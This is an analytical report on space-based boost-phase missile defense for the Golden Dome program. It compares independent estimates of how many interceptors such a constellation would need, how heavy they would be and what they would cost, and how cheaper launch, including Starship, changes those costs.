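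The shorter release times depend on better equipment. Canavan argued in 2003 that improved early-warning satellites would make 30 seconds possible. Stein and colleagues include 15 seconds to represent a breakthrough in sensors combined with highly automated command. Their modeling suggests that the Congressional Budget Office assumed a release time close to 15 seconds when it estimated that ten missiles would require 7,800 satellites. Forecast International's *Orbits, Budgets, and Absenteeism* attributes that number to the short time each satellite spends over a target. A 15-second release time would leave practically no time for a human decision, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch or a research rocket.

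Another way to gain time is to fire before knowing exactly where the missile is going. *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (Priedhorsky and Wells, 2026) simulated interceptors that launch as soon as the defender identifies a threat and correct their course as better tracking data arrives. It found that this could substantially reduce the number of interceptors needed. The interceptors would need motors with highly adjustable thrust, and the study did not address how to detect the launch early enough. Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that has proposed an orbital defense, appeared to suggest that AI-assisted tracking would also allow very early firing. Wright objects that an interceptor fired toward an uncertain point needs more fuel to correct its course, which makes it heavier.

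Firing interceptors earlier can reduce the number needed only so far. Even if they left the instant the missiles launched, the defender would need about 19,600 for Hami at the 190-second burn time. Better tracking could help much more against fast-burn missiles, because each second saved is a larger share of a short window. In the North Korean case, reducing the release time from 45 seconds to 15 lowers the number needed from about 9,100 to 3,800.

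Raising the interceptors' burnout velocity from 4 to 8 km per second would also reduce the Hami constellation from about 27,300 to 7,100 satellites, but each satellite would be several times heavier. Latitude matters much less than speed or time. Extending coverage from 42.9° to 55.4°, far enough north for the Sarmat fields, enlarges the band by only about 21 percent.

### Missiles that compete for the same interceptors

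A constellation built for one launch site also covers every other site in the same latitude band. The 5,600 interceptors in the North Korean case would keep about four within reach of each site in that band, whether it is in North Korea, Iran, or elsewhere. If each country launched four missiles at the same moment, different interceptors would respond to each salvo, so the defender would not need a separate constellation for each country.

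Only the few interceptors near a launch site can stop the missiles launched from it. With 27,319 interceptors in orbit, about 110 would be within reach of Hami at any moment. An interceptor would cross the full width of the area within reach in about three minutes, and others would keep arriving. Spacing out the launches would give the defender time to get new interceptors in range, so an attacker would do better to launch all its missiles at once.

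The distance between two missile bases determines whether the same interceptors have to cover both at once. The interceptors that can reach missiles from a base lie within a circle around it. If the bases are more than twice the circles' radius apart, the circles do not overlap, and the defender needs only enough interceptors for the base that requires more. If the bases are closer, some interceptors lie in both circles, and each of these can hit a missile from either base but not both.

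Stein and colleagues size their constellation against China for the Hami silo field alone because it is the densest. But density makes little difference when the interceptors can travel 640 km and the field's radius is only 25 km. Yumen, the field to the southeast, is slightly less dense, with 120 silos within about 30 km of its center, but it would need about 29,400 interceptors, 7 percent more than Hami.

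The two fields are also too close together to treat separately. They are roughly 400 km apart, and their circles overlap at any distance under 1,330 km. More than 60 percent of the interceptors that could reach one field could also reach the other. If China launched all 230 missiles together, the defender would need about 41,000 interceptors, 50 percent more than for Hami alone.

China's third large field, near Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, has 90 silos and lies about 1,000 km east of Yumen. Its circle overlaps Yumen's only slightly, so the same constellation of about 41,000 interceptors would be enough to engage missiles from all 320 silos. If the silos were all in one place, nearly 80,000 interceptors would be needed.

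Russia's Sarmat sites are also far enough apart to help the defender. Besides the 34 silos at Dombarovsky, Russia has 28 at Uzhur in Siberia, about 2,000 km away. If each interceptor can reach 1,312 km, the areas from which interceptors could cover the two sites overlap by only about 12 percent, and the 2,646 interceptors sized for Dombarovsky would be just enough for both. North Korea is much smaller, and if it launched four more fast-burn missiles from a second base close to the first, the defender would need about 11,300 interceptors instead of 5,600.

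Scattering missiles widely therefore makes the defender's task easier. If North Korea spread its four trucks over a circle 200 km in radius, the defender would need only about 1,900 interceptors, according to the formula. An attacker has reason to launch from one small area, but missiles kept close together are easier to destroy in a counterforce strike.

### What the formula leaves out

The model assumes that an interceptor reaches full speed instantly. A real interceptor takes time to accelerate, so it covers less distance. *Space-Based Missile Defense*, a model from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, includes this delay. In 170 seconds, an interceptor would travel 1,020 km at a constant 6 km per second, but only about 836 km if it first had to accelerate to that speed at ten times the force of gravity.

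Wright assumes a higher acceleration, 15 times gravity. An interceptor would then take 27 seconds to reach 4 km per second, which would shorten its reach by about 54 km. This loss is modest for Hami, where the number of interceptors required rises from about 27,300 to 32,400. For the North Korean base, it is almost a fifth of the total reach, and the number required rises from about 5,600 to 8,700.

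Other simplifications in the model also favor the defender. It ignores the vertical distance between the missile and the interceptor. Wright calculates that a missile with a three-minute burn would stop accelerating at an altitude of about 200 km, so an interceptor orbiting at 300 km must use part of its reach to descend about 100 km. The model also ignores that the interceptor must strike about five seconds before the engines would have stopped, so that the warhead falls short. Finally, it uses the Earth's surface area, although the satellites are spread over a sphere 300 km higher, which has about 10 percent more area.

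Together with acceleration, these corrections would raise the requirement to about 15,000 interceptors for North Korea and about 39,000 for Hami. The North Korean figure assumes the same 100 km descent, but a fast-burn missile would probably stop accelerating at a lower altitude, which would raise the number further.

The formula can also overstate the number of interceptors needed, because it treats the satellites as evenly spread across the band. In fact they bunch together near its northern and southern edges, where each orbit levels off before turning back toward the equator. Canavan and Teller thought their approximation agreed with more exact calculations to within 10 to 20 percent, but the error can be larger when the target is close to the edge. Over much of North Korea, satellites in orbits tilted at 42.9° would be one and a half to two times as dense as the band's average. Choosing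 the tilt to suit the target could reduce the North Korean requirement by a third to a half, and the Hami requirement by about a third.

With both sets of corrections, the North Korean case would need roughly 7,500 to 10,000 interceptors and the Hami case about 25,000. The original estimates are therefore reasonable approximations, despite the large errors behind them. If the defender chose orbits that also covered Russia, it would lose some of the benefit of bunching, because satellites in those orbits would be densest farther north.

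An average of one interceptor within reach of a missile does not guarantee one at every moment. The circles that interceptors cover cannot fit together without overlapping or leaving gaps, and the gaps move as the satellites do. Wright describes 2,000 satellites in 20 nearly polar orbits. Each interceptor needs a reach of about 500 km for at least one to be within reach of every launch site above 25° latitude. About 650 satellites with that reach would be enough for the whole globe according to the averaging formula. Wright's arrangement needs about three times as many, partly because polar orbits crowd together near the poles and partly because the circles overlap.

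The defender has to close the gaps in coverage because an attacker can find them. Satellites follow predictable paths, and Wright points out that any country able to build a long-range missile could track them and launch when coverage was thinnest. This problem is most serious for small salvos, because one or two missing interceptors are a large share of the four needed for the North Korean base but a small share of the 110 needed for Hami.

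The model also assumes that every interceptor hits. A second shot at each missile would make up for some of the misses, but would require twice as many interceptors within reach and so twice as many in orbit, or about 54,600 for Hami alone. Some engineers have suggested making interceptors lighter and less reliable and firing them in pairs. Wright notes that this would save nothing unless each interceptor weighed and cost half as much, which does not look feasible without making it much less capable.

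## What have independent studies found such a system would need and cost?

Several groups outside the Pentagon have calculated how many interceptors a boost-phase defense would need, and most have also estimated the cost. Their estimates range from about $8 billion to more than $6 trillion, mainly because they assumed very different attacks. The lowest covers a first set of interceptors against one slow-burning North Korean missile, and the highest covers 20 years of defense against 250 missiles launched together.

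The older studies considered defense against a single missile. A 2003 American Physical Society study found that this would take at least 700 interceptors in orbit against liquid-fuel missiles and 1,600 against solid-fuel ones, according to *Cheap Method for Shielding a City from Rocket and Nuclear Warhead Impacts* (2008), a paper on another form of defense. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office restated in current dollars its own 2004 estimates and those published in 2012 by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The estimates ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000, according to C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). Both studies assumed launch prices of roughly $10,000 a pound.

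Three newer estimates have largely replaced these. The American Physical Society updated its work in February 2025. That September, Todd Harrison, a defense budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, published a cost model and discussed it in *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office published *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) in May 2026.

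| Study | Attack | Interceptor speed | Release time | Number in orbit | Cost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society, 2025 | One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 4 km/s | 65 seconds | 400 | $8–13 billion | First set only |
| American Physical Society, 2025 | Ten Hwasong-15s | 4 km/s | 95 seconds | 5,500 | $100–180 billion | First set only |
| American Physical Society, 2025 | Ten Hwasong-18s (solid fuel) | 4 km/s | 75 seconds | 36,000 | — | — |
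| Harrison, 2025 | 250 missiles | — | — | 249,500 | Over $6 trillion | 20 years |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2026 | Ten ICBMs | — | About 15 seconds, as Stein and colleagues infer | 7,800 | $743 billion | 20 years |

### Old and new North Korean missiles

The Physical Society's panel looked only at North Korea, whose newer missiles are much harder to intercept than its older ones because they burn out sooner. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and the newer, solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170. The panel assumed interceptors that accelerate at ten times the force of gravity. It calculated how many interceptors the defender would need if they were fired almost automatically, and if the defender first took 30 seconds to decide.

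| Attack | Automatic firing | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Allowing half a minute to decide whether to fire increases the constellation needed against the liquid-fuel missile by roughly a quarter to a third, but more than doubles the one needed against the solid-fuel missile. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the panel, gave a slightly higher figure of 40,000 for ten solid-fuel missiles in his 2026 talk *The "Golden Dome"*.

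The panel's estimates are higher than those from the averaging formula of Stein and colleagues. For one Hwasong-18 and automatic firing, the formula gives about 725 interceptors after allowing for acceleration, compared with the panel's 1,600. The panel's method guarantees that at least one interceptor is within reach of each missile at every moment, while the formula calculates how many are needed to have one within reach on average.

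The panel's other assumptions favored the defender. It assumed that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures. It also left Alaska and the northern parts of the Midwest and both coasts out of the area to be defended. These places are closer to North Korea, so a missile aimed at them can reach the speed it needs before its fuel runs out. To protect Alaska from a Hwasong-18, an interceptor would have to strike 20 seconds earlier. By the averaging formula, that would raise the number of interceptors by more than half with automatic firing, and nearly double it if the defender took 30 seconds to decide.

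To estimate the cost, the panel started with the 549 kg interceptor from its 2003 study and cut its mass by 30 percent to account for progress in electronics and sensors. That left about 400 kg, to which it added 200 kg for a life jacket like those of Brilliant Pebbles. At the Research Council's 2012 prices of $19–32 million per tonne for hardware and $13–22 million per tonne for launch, each satellite would cost $19–32 million to build and launch. The panel acknowledged that commercial companies now build and launch satellites for far less, but it knew of no Pentagon program that had achieved such savings across a whole system.

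The panel's totals do not include replacement satellites. If satellites lasted five years, a 20-year defense against ten Hwasong-15s would need four sets, which would cost $400–720 billion at the same prices.

### The Budget Office's 7,800 satellites

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of its own design for a system that would meet the requirements of Trump's executive order, because the Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes at length from the CBO report's description of the orbital layer.

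The satellites would orbit at altitudes of about 300 to 500 km, where the thin air slowly drags them down, so each would last about five years. To keep 7,800 in orbit, the Pentagon would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year after the first set, for a total of roughly 30,000 satellites over 20 years. At an average of $22 million each, those satellites would cost about $660 billion. The report estimates that acquiring the whole layer would cost $723 billion and operating it would cost $1 billion a year, for a total of $743 billion over 20 years.

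The full $1.2 trillion system, in 2026 dollars, also includes three large ground-based interceptor sites (one is the existing base in Alaska), four land-based versions of the Navy's Aegis system and 35 regional defenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*. Without the orbital interceptors, the total would fall to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reported.

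A defense that can engage ten ICBMs will not necessarily stop all of them. In the report's example, the defender keeps 20 interceptors within reach so that it can fire two at each missile. If each shot had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the defender would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping all ten.

The Budget Office assumed a constellation that is fairly small despite its high price. It has 7,800 satellites to counter ten missiles, while the Physical Society's panel would call for 36,000 if the missiles burned solid fuel and a person had time to decide whether to fire. Stein and colleagues inferred that the Budget Office had the defender firing at about 15 seconds, which would explain part of the difference. If the defender instead fired at 75 seconds and the missiles burned for three minutes, the averaging formula would raise the number of satellites from 7,800 to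 roughly 19,000.

Firing that fast would require sensors, computers and interceptors to exchange data almost instantly. The Arms Control Association asks whether the Pentagon will prove it can meet its own requirements for this exchange before spending billions on interceptors that would be useless without it.

### Harrison's quarter of a million

Other people can run Harrison's model with their own numbers. *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock* (Erwin, 2025) reports that Harrison demonstrated it publicly and invited critics to prove the results wrong. *Griffin* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the study compares basic, moderate and robust constellations for several tasks, including boost-phase and midcourse interception.

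Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026) cites one study's largest estimate, in which a constellation able to intercept 250 missiles in the boost phase would need 249,500 interceptors and cost more than $6 trillion over 20 years. A full attack by either major rival could involve more than 250 missiles, since the same fact sheet lists about 350 ICBMs for Russia and about 400 for China.

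Intercepting missiles in midcourse instead would require only 100,000 interceptors and lower the cost to nearly $1.5 trillion. Midcourse lasts several times as long as the boost phase, so each interceptor can reach targets much farther away. Mike Griffin, a former Pentagon technology chief, has called midcourse interception the low-hanging fruit of space-based defense. But the defender would again have to distinguish warheads from decoys. Wright adds that an orbital interceptor striking early in midcourse would leave less time to do this than a ground-based one does.

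Harrison also priced complete shields that combine orbital interceptors with defenses on land, at sea and in the air. One would quickly put a limited number of interceptors into orbit to counter up to five ballistic missiles and would cost $471 billion over 20 years, according to Briefly's *Trump's Golden Dome will cost 10 to 100 times more*. Harrison's "Robust All-Threat Defense", designed to come as close as possible to what Trump promised, would cost $3.6 trillion in 2026 dollars, according to the study as quoted by the Association of Air Force Missileers. The boost-phase constellation against 250 missiles would by itself cost more than $6 trillion.

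### Where the estimates part ways

The studies agree fairly well on how many interceptors each additional missile requires. The Budget Office's constellation has 780 for each missile, and Harrison's has about 1,000. The Physical Society's panel estimated 550 for each Hwasong-15 if the defender takes time to decide, and 3,600 for each Hwasong-18. The Hwasong-18 figure is higher because that missile uses solid fuel and burns for only a short time, and because the panel allowed half a minute for a decision.

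The studies disagree more about what it costs to keep one interceptor in orbit. Over 20 years, including replacement satellites, it costs about $95 million in the Budget Office's constellation and about $24 million in Harrison's. Harrison's constellation is more than 30 times larger, which may explain part of the gap, since unit costs usually fall as factories make more of something. Nobody has built an operational interceptor satellite, so every estimate of its price relies on comparison with something else.

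The Budget Office estimates that a defense against about ten missiles would cost $743 billion over 20 years, just above the $400–720 billion that the Physical Society's figures imply for ten liquid-fuel missiles over the same period. The agreement is partly luck, because the studies made different assumptions. The Physical Society's panel used old launch prices and a cautious release time, while the Budget Office used a low launch price and a very short release time.

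### Why a faster interceptor is so much heavier

Faster interceptors would allow a smaller constellation, but they need much more fuel. A rocket must accelerate the fuel it has yet to burn as well as its payload, so each extra kilometer per second costs more than the last. Engineers calculate this with the rocket equation:

starting mass / final mass = e^(speed gained / exhaust speed)

where e is about 2.718. Wright assumes a solid-fuel booster with an effective exhaust speed of 2.75 km per second. With that exhaust speed, the ratio doubles for every additional 1.9 km per second. The real penalty is larger, because more fuel also needs a heavier casing.

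Wright estimates the mass of an interceptor satellite by starting with the kill vehicle at its center, which homes in on the missile and hits it. Without fuel, the kill vehicle weighs about 30 kg. Almost half of that is the four thrusters that push it sideways, and another 6.6 kg is sensors. Because a missile under power can swerve, the kill vehicle needs enough fuel to change its velocity by 2.5 km per second as it closes in. The fuel and tanks bring its mass to about 95 kg.

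A two-stage booster then has to throw those 95 kg toward the missile. Finally, the satellite needs a life jacket. Wright sets its mass at 40 percent of the interceptor's, which is lower than in earlier studies. For a burnout velocity of V km per second, these assumptions give

satellite mass = 1.4 × 95 kg / (1.1 × e^(−V/5.5) − 0.1)²

The table combines this formula with the one Stein and colleagues use to count interceptors. It uses their Hami case, with a release time of 30 seconds.

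| Burnout velocity | Mass of one satellite | Satellites for Hami | Total mass in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km/s | 0.5 tonnes | 47,400 | 21,800 tonnes |
| 4 km/s | 0.7 tonnes | 27,300 | 19,500 tonnes |
| 6 km/s | 1.8 tonnes | 12,500 | 22,800 tonnes |
| 8 km/s | 5.4 tonnes | 7,100 | 38,300 tonnes |

Doubling the interceptor's speed from 4 to 8 km per second cuts the number of satellites needed by almost three-quarters but nearly doubles the mass that rockets must lift. Interceptors slower than 4 km per second also raise the total mass, because the defender needs so many more of them. The Physical Society's 2003 study also found that total mass was lowest at about 4 km per second, which is why the 2025 panel chose that speed.

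The lightest constellation is not always the cheapest. If most of the money goes to each kill vehicle's sensors and thrusters, and fuel is cheap to launch, a defender might save money by buying fewer, faster interceptors. Their speed is limited, however, because under Wright's assumptions the required mass grows without limit as the burnout velocity approaches 13 km per second.

### Brilliant Swarms

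In March 2025 Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a far lighter and cheaper system. Its *Brilliant Swarms Is a Space-Based Missile Defense System* describes small satellites that autonomously track and intercept missiles launched singly or in groups by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The company told reporters that 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kg each would cost about $25 billion to develop and deploy. Trey Obering, a retired general who once headed the Missile Defense Agency, helped present the proposal.

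Wright's fueled kill vehicle alone is heavier than the largest of these satellites. To find out what satellites the plan would need, Wright modeled the company's original layout, in which satellites travel in groups of five along 20 nearly polar orbits. The groups are so far apart that each interceptor must be able to reach about 950 km to leave no gaps. If the defender fires 75 seconds after a solid-fuel missile launches, the interceptor has only 100 seconds to reach it. Even accelerating at 15 times the force of gravity throughout, it would cover only about 735 km, so no amount of fuel would be enough. If the defender fires at 45 seconds, the interceptor could just cover the distance, but its satellite would weigh nearly 20 tonnes.

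Spacing the satellites evenly would reduce the distance each has to reach to about 500 km. Each satellite would still weigh about 2.5 tonnes if the defender allowed 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, or 855 kg if it allowed no decision time. Even spacing would also break up the groups of five, so in much of the sky only one interceptor could reach a missile. The defender would need 10,000 satellites to restore five at each point.

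Wright also tested a compromise, a 240 kg satellite three times as heavy as the largest that Booz Allen proposed. The kill vehicle and life jacket leave only enough mass for a booster that adds 1.45 km per second. 2,000 of these satellites would cover 23 percent of the sky at 45° latitude if they were evenly spread and fired with no time allowed for a decision, and closing the gaps would take about 14,000.

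Wright accepts Booz Allen's figure of about $10 million per satellite but objects to the period the company's estimate covers. Booz Allen expects a satellite to last four or five years, so over 20 years the Pentagon would have to buy three or four more sets at $20 billion each. This would raise the total from $25 billion to between $85 billion and $105 billion. Those totals are for the light satellites, which Wright concludes could not do the job. At the Physical Society's prices per tonne, 2,000 satellites weighing 2.5 tonnes each would cost roughly $160–270 billion for the first set alone.

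Wright's calculations apply to the plan as Booz Allen announced it, and the company has said that some details may change. But the difference in mass is too large for minor changes to eliminate.

### Lighter interceptors and earlier shots

Some engineers think the outside studies underestimate how much electronics have improved. A column in Aerospace America criticizes Harrison for citing a 2004 report in which an interceptor weighed 900 kg. It argues that advances in microelectronics behind smartphones and miniature satellites now allow much smaller interceptors. This argument has some merit. The Physical Society's panel accepted a 30 percent cut from its 2003 figure and mentioned that the physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol had suggested 50 percent.

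In Wright's formula, the mass of every other part of the satellite is proportional to the mass of the kill vehicle, so halving the 30 kg kill vehicle would halve the mass of the whole satellite. An interceptor built only for the boost phase could leave out the sensor that looks for cold objects in space, which would cut about 3 kg from the kill vehicle and therefore about a tenth of the satellite's mass.

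To bring a 4 km per second satellite down to 80 kg, however, the kill vehicle would have to weigh less than 3.5 kg without fuel. For the evenly spread version of Brilliant Swarms, with 30 seconds to decide, it would have to weigh about 1 kg. Microelectronics cannot provide most of that reduction, because much of the mass is in thrusters and optics. The lightest suitable thrusters Wright found on the market weigh 3.3 kg each, and the vehicle needs four. A smaller vehicle could use weaker thrusters, but its telescope cannot shrink far without losing much of its ability to see faint, distant objects. Lowell Wood's pebbles also became more than ten times heavier between the first proposal and the flight hardware.

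Priedhorsky and Wells propose saving time by firing before the missile's path is known. Both served on the Physical Society's panel, which assumed that a defender would detect a missile, then track it for 15 to 20 seconds before firing.

An ordinary interceptor would waste much of this head start because its booster burns out within about half a minute, leaving only the kill vehicle's small fuel supply to correct its course. With the adjustable motors that Priedhorsky and Wells call for, an interceptor could start at low thrust in roughly the right direction and save most of its fuel until the missile's path became clear.

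Their simulations show that firing earlier would substantially reduce the number of interceptors needed. According to the averaging formula, firing 15 seconds earlier at a Hwasong-18 would shrink the constellation by roughly a quarter if the defender fired automatically, and by roughly a third if it took 30 seconds to decide. These are upper limits for that head start, because changing course uses fuel that could have carried the interceptor farther. Cutting the panel's 36,000 interceptors by a third would still leave about 24,000 for ten missiles.

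Priedhorsky and Wells call early detection a significant technical challenge and leave it for later work. Their method also does not give anyone more time to judge whether a rising rocket is an attack.

### Are the studies pricing the wrong system?

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects the outside estimates. His program office puts the cost at $185 billion, and he said of analysts with much higher figures that "they're not estimating what I'm building", according to the Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary*. The foundation points out that the program has not disclosed its design or the assumptions behind its price, including how many interceptors it would buy.

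Guetlein may well be right that the designs differ. The Budget Office also suggested that the Pentagon might be planning a more limited system than the one in the office's report, or expecting other parts of the defense budget to pay for some of it, or both. The Pentagon's figure also seems to cover fewer years.

A different design could cost less if it engaged fewer missiles at once, covered fewer latitudes, fired sooner or intercepted in midcourse. Cheaper factories could also lower the price of each satellite. But no classified design can change the orbital motion and burn times that make the absentee ratio so high. The objection therefore applies more to the dollar figures than to the numbers of interceptors.

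In April 2026, General Guetlein said the program did not yet know whether it could build boost-phase interceptors "at scale" and affordably, Defense One reported. If it could not make them affordable, he said, they would not go into production.

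## Does cheap launch change the result?

Launch has become much cheaper since Brilliant Pebbles ended, removing a large part of the expected cost of an orbital defense. Some supporters of Golden Dome argue that this makes such a defense affordable now. But launch accounts for less than a tenth of the total cost of the designs that the Congressional Budget Office repriced in 2025, so further cuts in launch prices cannot save much unless the satellites also become cheap. Launch prices also have no direct effect on the absentee ratio.

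### Old designs at new launch prices

Senators Deb Fischer and Angus King asked the Congressional Budget Office how much current launch prices would save. In May 2025 it replied with new cost estimates for its own 2004 designs and the National Research Council's 2012 designs. The average launch price had fallen from roughly $10,000 a pound in those studies to about $1,200 (roughly $2,650 per kilogram), according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings* (2025).

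The table shows the cheapest and the most expensive designs in the letter, with figures from C4ISRNET and the Arms Control Association. The last row is the total cost minus the cost of launch.

| | Budget Office design, 2004 | Research Council design, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit | 1,308 | 2,000 |
| Mass of each satellite | 1.3 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| 20-year cost at the old launch prices | $264 billion | $831 billion |
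| Launch share of that cost | $116 billion | $335 billion |
| 20-year cost at 2025 launch prices | $161 billion | $542 billion |
| Launch share of that cost | $13 billion | $47 billion |
| Everything except launch | $148 billion | $495 billion |

The fall in launch prices cut the cost of the first design by $103 billion and the second by $289 billion. Free launch would save only another $13 billion on the first and $47 billion on the second.

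Both designs dealt with very small attacks. *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Arthur and Samanta Roy 2004), the Budget Office's original study, describes constellations designed to keep two interceptors within reach of a single ICBM launched from North Korea or Iran. This took 368 satellites against a liquid-fuel missile that burned for five minutes and 1,308 against a solid-fuel missile that burned for three. The Arms Control Association lists the 1,308 satellites as a defense against liquid-fuel missiles, but the 2004 study gives that number only for solid-fuel ones. The Research Council's design also covered only North Korea and Iran.

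The Budget Office warned that newer threats could cancel the savings, because North Korea now has more and better ICBMs and Golden Dome is also supposed to stop attacks from countries with forces comparable to U.S. forces. Lower launch prices cut the total cost by 35 to 39 percent, so a constellation roughly 50 to 65 percent larger would cost as much as the original did at the old prices. Engaging two missiles launched together would require about twice as many satellites as engaging one, which would more than cancel the savings.

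A lighter interceptor saved more in the 2004 study than cheaper launch did in the 2025 letter. Arthur and Samanta Roy also priced a design with a kill vehicle of 30 kg rather than 140 kg and a speed of 6 km per second rather than 4. That system needed 516 satellites against a solid-fuel missile and cost about two-thirds less. The Heritage Foundation's *CBO's Cost Estimate for Boost-Phase Missile Defenses* urged the Pentagon to focus on such lighter, faster vehicles. The 30 kg figure now looks too low, since Wright estimates that a kill vehicle would weigh about 95 kg with its fuel.

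### From the Space Shuttle to Starship

*Starship's real test may begin after launch* (Galinger, 2026) puts the cost of launch in the era of the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, at about $54,500 per kilogram. The usual comparison today is with SpaceX's Falcon 9, which has a reusable first stage. Stein and colleagues report that SpaceX raised the price of a dedicated launch to $74 million in early 2026. The rocket can carry about 17,500 kg if SpaceX recovers the first stage, so a customer who fills it pays about $4,200 per kilogram. Lower figures usually assume a heavier load or an older price. The US Air Force paid about 50 percent more than commercial customers in 2020, probably because of extra security.

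A 2024 report put SpaceX's own cost much lower, at as little as $15 million per launch, or $857 per kilogram. Customers therefore pay about five times what a launch costs SpaceX, and a cheaper rocket will not necessarily lower the price they pay by the same proportion.

Some launch prices have risen recently. Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that SpaceX's rate for small satellites sharing a rocket rose from $5,000 per kilogram in 2019 to $7,000 in 2026. The article forecasts that Falcon 9 will retire around 2028. Russell's *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say* (2026) reports that rival launch companies do not expect prices to keep falling as SpaceX phases out Falcon 9.

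Starship, the intended successor, could lower costs much further because SpaceX designed it to carry more than 100 tonnes and to have two reusable stages. It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 satellites before an engine failure cut the mission short. On the next flight, on November 13, the upper stage again reached orbit and released 26 satellites, but the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to the launch tower as planned (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026).

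The upper stage, however, returned to Texas after 22.5 hours, and the tower's mechanical arms caught it (Boyle 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). SpaceX had already caught three boosters of an earlier version and flown two of them again (David 2026, *Starship Flight 15*). After 15 flights, it had not yet recovered both stages from the same flight.

Starship has no published price, but Nexithon Technologies cites a projection of $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Some projections go below $100, but Brown (2026) points out in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* that these depend on full reuse, frequent flights and full loads. If Starship cost SpaceX $100 per kilogram and the company kept its Falcon 9 markup, customers would pay about $490. The Budget Office assumed almost the same price, $500, in its 2026 estimate, according to The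 War Zone. The estimate therefore already includes most of the benefit that Starship might bring, and it still came to $743 billion for a defense against ten missiles.

A low price would also be of little use if Starship were fully booked. Stein and colleagues expect SpaceX to use the rocket mostly for its own communications satellites and for data centers in orbit.

### The cost of a satellite once launch is nearly free

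The next table shows the combined launch and hardware cost of the 715 kg satellite that Stein and colleagues calculated for a 4 km per second interceptor. It uses two hardware prices, $1.3 million, based on Brilliant Pebbles, and the Budget Office's $22 million.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost | Total with $1.3 million hardware | Total with $22 million hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54,500 (Space Shuttle) | $39.0 million | $40.3 million | $61.0 million |
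| $4,200 (Falcon 9 list price) | $3.0 million | $4.3 million | $25.0 million |
| $857 (Falcon 9 internal cost) | $0.6 million | $1.9 million | $22.6 million |
| $500 (Budget Office, 2026) | $0.4 million | $1.7 million | $22.4 million |
| $100 (hope for Starship) | $0.07 million | $1.4 million | $22.1 million |

Cutting the launch price from $4,200 to $100 per kilogram would reduce the cost of the cheap satellite by about two-thirds, but the cost of the expensive one by only 12 percent. For the 27,319 satellites in the Hami case, the total would fall from $118 billion to $37 billion with cheap hardware, or from $683 billion to $603 billion with expensive hardware.

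The $1.3 million figure is probably far too low. It comes from a 1991 estimate of $2.5 billion for 4,600 pebbles and their life jackets, or about $543,000 each at the time. The same estimate listed another $3.9 billion for project management, integration and contract fees, which would raise the price to about $3.4 million per pebble in today's money. Brilliant Pebbles' designers also expected a satellite of less than 100 kg, while the one in the table weighs 715 kg.

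Hardware that the Pentagon has bought costs much more. The Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs almost $30 million, including its booster. The kill vehicle on some of the ground-based interceptors that defend the United States cost about $39 million in 2010, or $60 million in today's dollars. But the Pentagon bought these weapons in small numbers, and a factory making thousands should be able to lower the price.

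General Guetlein has said that the Budget Office's assumed price would not meet the program's affordability targets and that the Pentagon is pressing companies for cheaper designs, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate*. If the companies succeed, launch will again be a noticeable share of the cost. For example, launching a $5 million satellite at Falcon 9's list price would add 60 percent to its cost.

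Public discussion has sometimes ignored the cost of the hardware. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No, Space-Based Missile Defense Will Not Cost Only $20 Billion* objected to one widely quoted figure because it covered only launch costs.

### Buying speed with cheap launch

Cheap launch could also help indirectly by making heavier, faster interceptors affordable, so that fewer would be needed. The table shows the effect on the cost of the Hami constellation with a 30-second release time, using the satellite masses and numbers that Stein and colleagues calculated.

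| Burnout velocity | Satellites | $1.3 million hardware, launch at $4,200/kg | $1.3 million hardware, launch at $100/kg | $22 million hardware, launch at $100/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/s | 27,319 | $118 billion | $37 billion | $603 billion |
| 6 km/s | 12,452 | $112 billion | $18 billion | $276 billion |
| 8 km/s | 7,094 | $171 billion | $13 billion | $160 billion |

With cheap hardware and today's launch prices, the fastest interceptors make the constellation more expensive, because each satellite weighs 5.4 tonnes. If launch cost $100 per kilogram, the same interceptors would cut the constellation's cost by almost two-thirds.

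These figures favor the faster interceptors because they assume that hardware costs the same at every speed. An 8 km per second interceptor needs a booster nine times as heavy as a 4 km per second one, and a much larger life jacket. Even with free launch, the faster interceptors would save money only if each satellite cost less than 3.9 times as much as a slower one. If hardware prices rose in proportion to mass, each would cost 7.6 times as much. The real increase is probably smaller, because rocket fuel is cheaper than sensors and computers.

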